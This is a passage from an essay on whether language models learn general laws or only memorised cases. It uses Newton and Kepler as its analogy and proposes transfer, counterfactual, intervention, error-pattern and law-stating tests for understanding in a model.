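| How long would our year be if the Sun were four times as massive? | No answer | No answer | 6 months |
| An apple accelerates at 9.8 m/s². What is the Moon's acceleration, 60 times as far from the Earth's centre? | No answer | No answer | 0.0027 m/s² |

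The stenographer's shorthand, however short, would give the same answers as Brahe's records. The question about the Moon tests transfer, and Newton applied this test to his own theory. He divided the apple's acceleration by 60² and compared the result with the acceleration that keeps the Moon in its orbit.

If Sutskever is right, transfer should improve as loss falls, and two models with the same loss should transfer about equally well. Researchers could test this by training several types of network to the same loss, then giving them all the same new task. Vafa and colleagues' network did badly on such a task, although the fairness of their test is in dispute. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever discussed why people generalise better than models, which suggests he no longer thinks good prediction is enough.

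Counterfactual tests change one circumstance and keep the rest the same. In a newly written detective novel, we could move the missing key from the butler's pocket to the niece's handbag and see whether the model's probabilities for the murderer's name change accordingly. A model that relied on the conventions of the genre would assign similar probabilities in both versions.

In *Words as Difference Makers*, the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch (2026) argues that language models learn by a version of the experimental method, which gives a reason to expect them to do well on these tests. With enough varied text, training can compare contexts that differ in some respect and register whether the next word changes. But writers usually change many things at once, where an experimenter would change only one, so the text may not show which difference mattered, as with the two lamps that usually matched.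 Pietsch also accepts that the resulting laws are very complex and tied to particular contexts, unlike those of physics. We might therefore expect good answers about familiar situations and worse ones elsewhere.

Interventions can test a theory in a similar way. A spacecraft with its engine running doesn't follow an ellipse around the Sun. An engineer who knows Newton's laws can add the engine's push to the Sun's pull, but Kepler's laws include no force to add it to. Researchers can also change a network's activations, as Balcells and colleagues did with belief states. If the network uses Newton's law of gravitation, doubling its represented distance from the star should cut the predicted acceleration to a quarter. We would have no reason to expect exactly that change if the network relied on a catalogue of remembered orbits.

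Queloz and Beckmann add that when someone understands a subject, their errors follow a pattern. Newton's theory failed measurably for Mercury, where the Sun's gravity is strongest, and hardly at all for planets further out. A collection of special cases would fail wherever none of the cases applied.

The remaining test is whether anybody can state the law so that others can use it. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet last seen in 1682 would return around the end of 1758. Because the theory had been stated, Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues could use it after Halley's death to calculate that Jupiter and Saturn would delay the comet by 618 days. The comet passed closest to the Sun within about a month of the date they gave.

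An opaque predictor might pass every other test and fail this one. Müller would see that as a practical inconvenience, but anyone who shares Chomsky's view of science would conclude that the scientific work had yet to be done.

A language model can recite Newton's law from textbooks, so a fair version of this test needs a law that nobody has published. Researchers could simulate orbits under an invented force, for example one inversely proportional to distance to the power 2.3, and train a predictor on the positions alone. They would then have to extract the exponent from the predictor and give it to a second group, who would use it to predict new orbits without access to the predictor.
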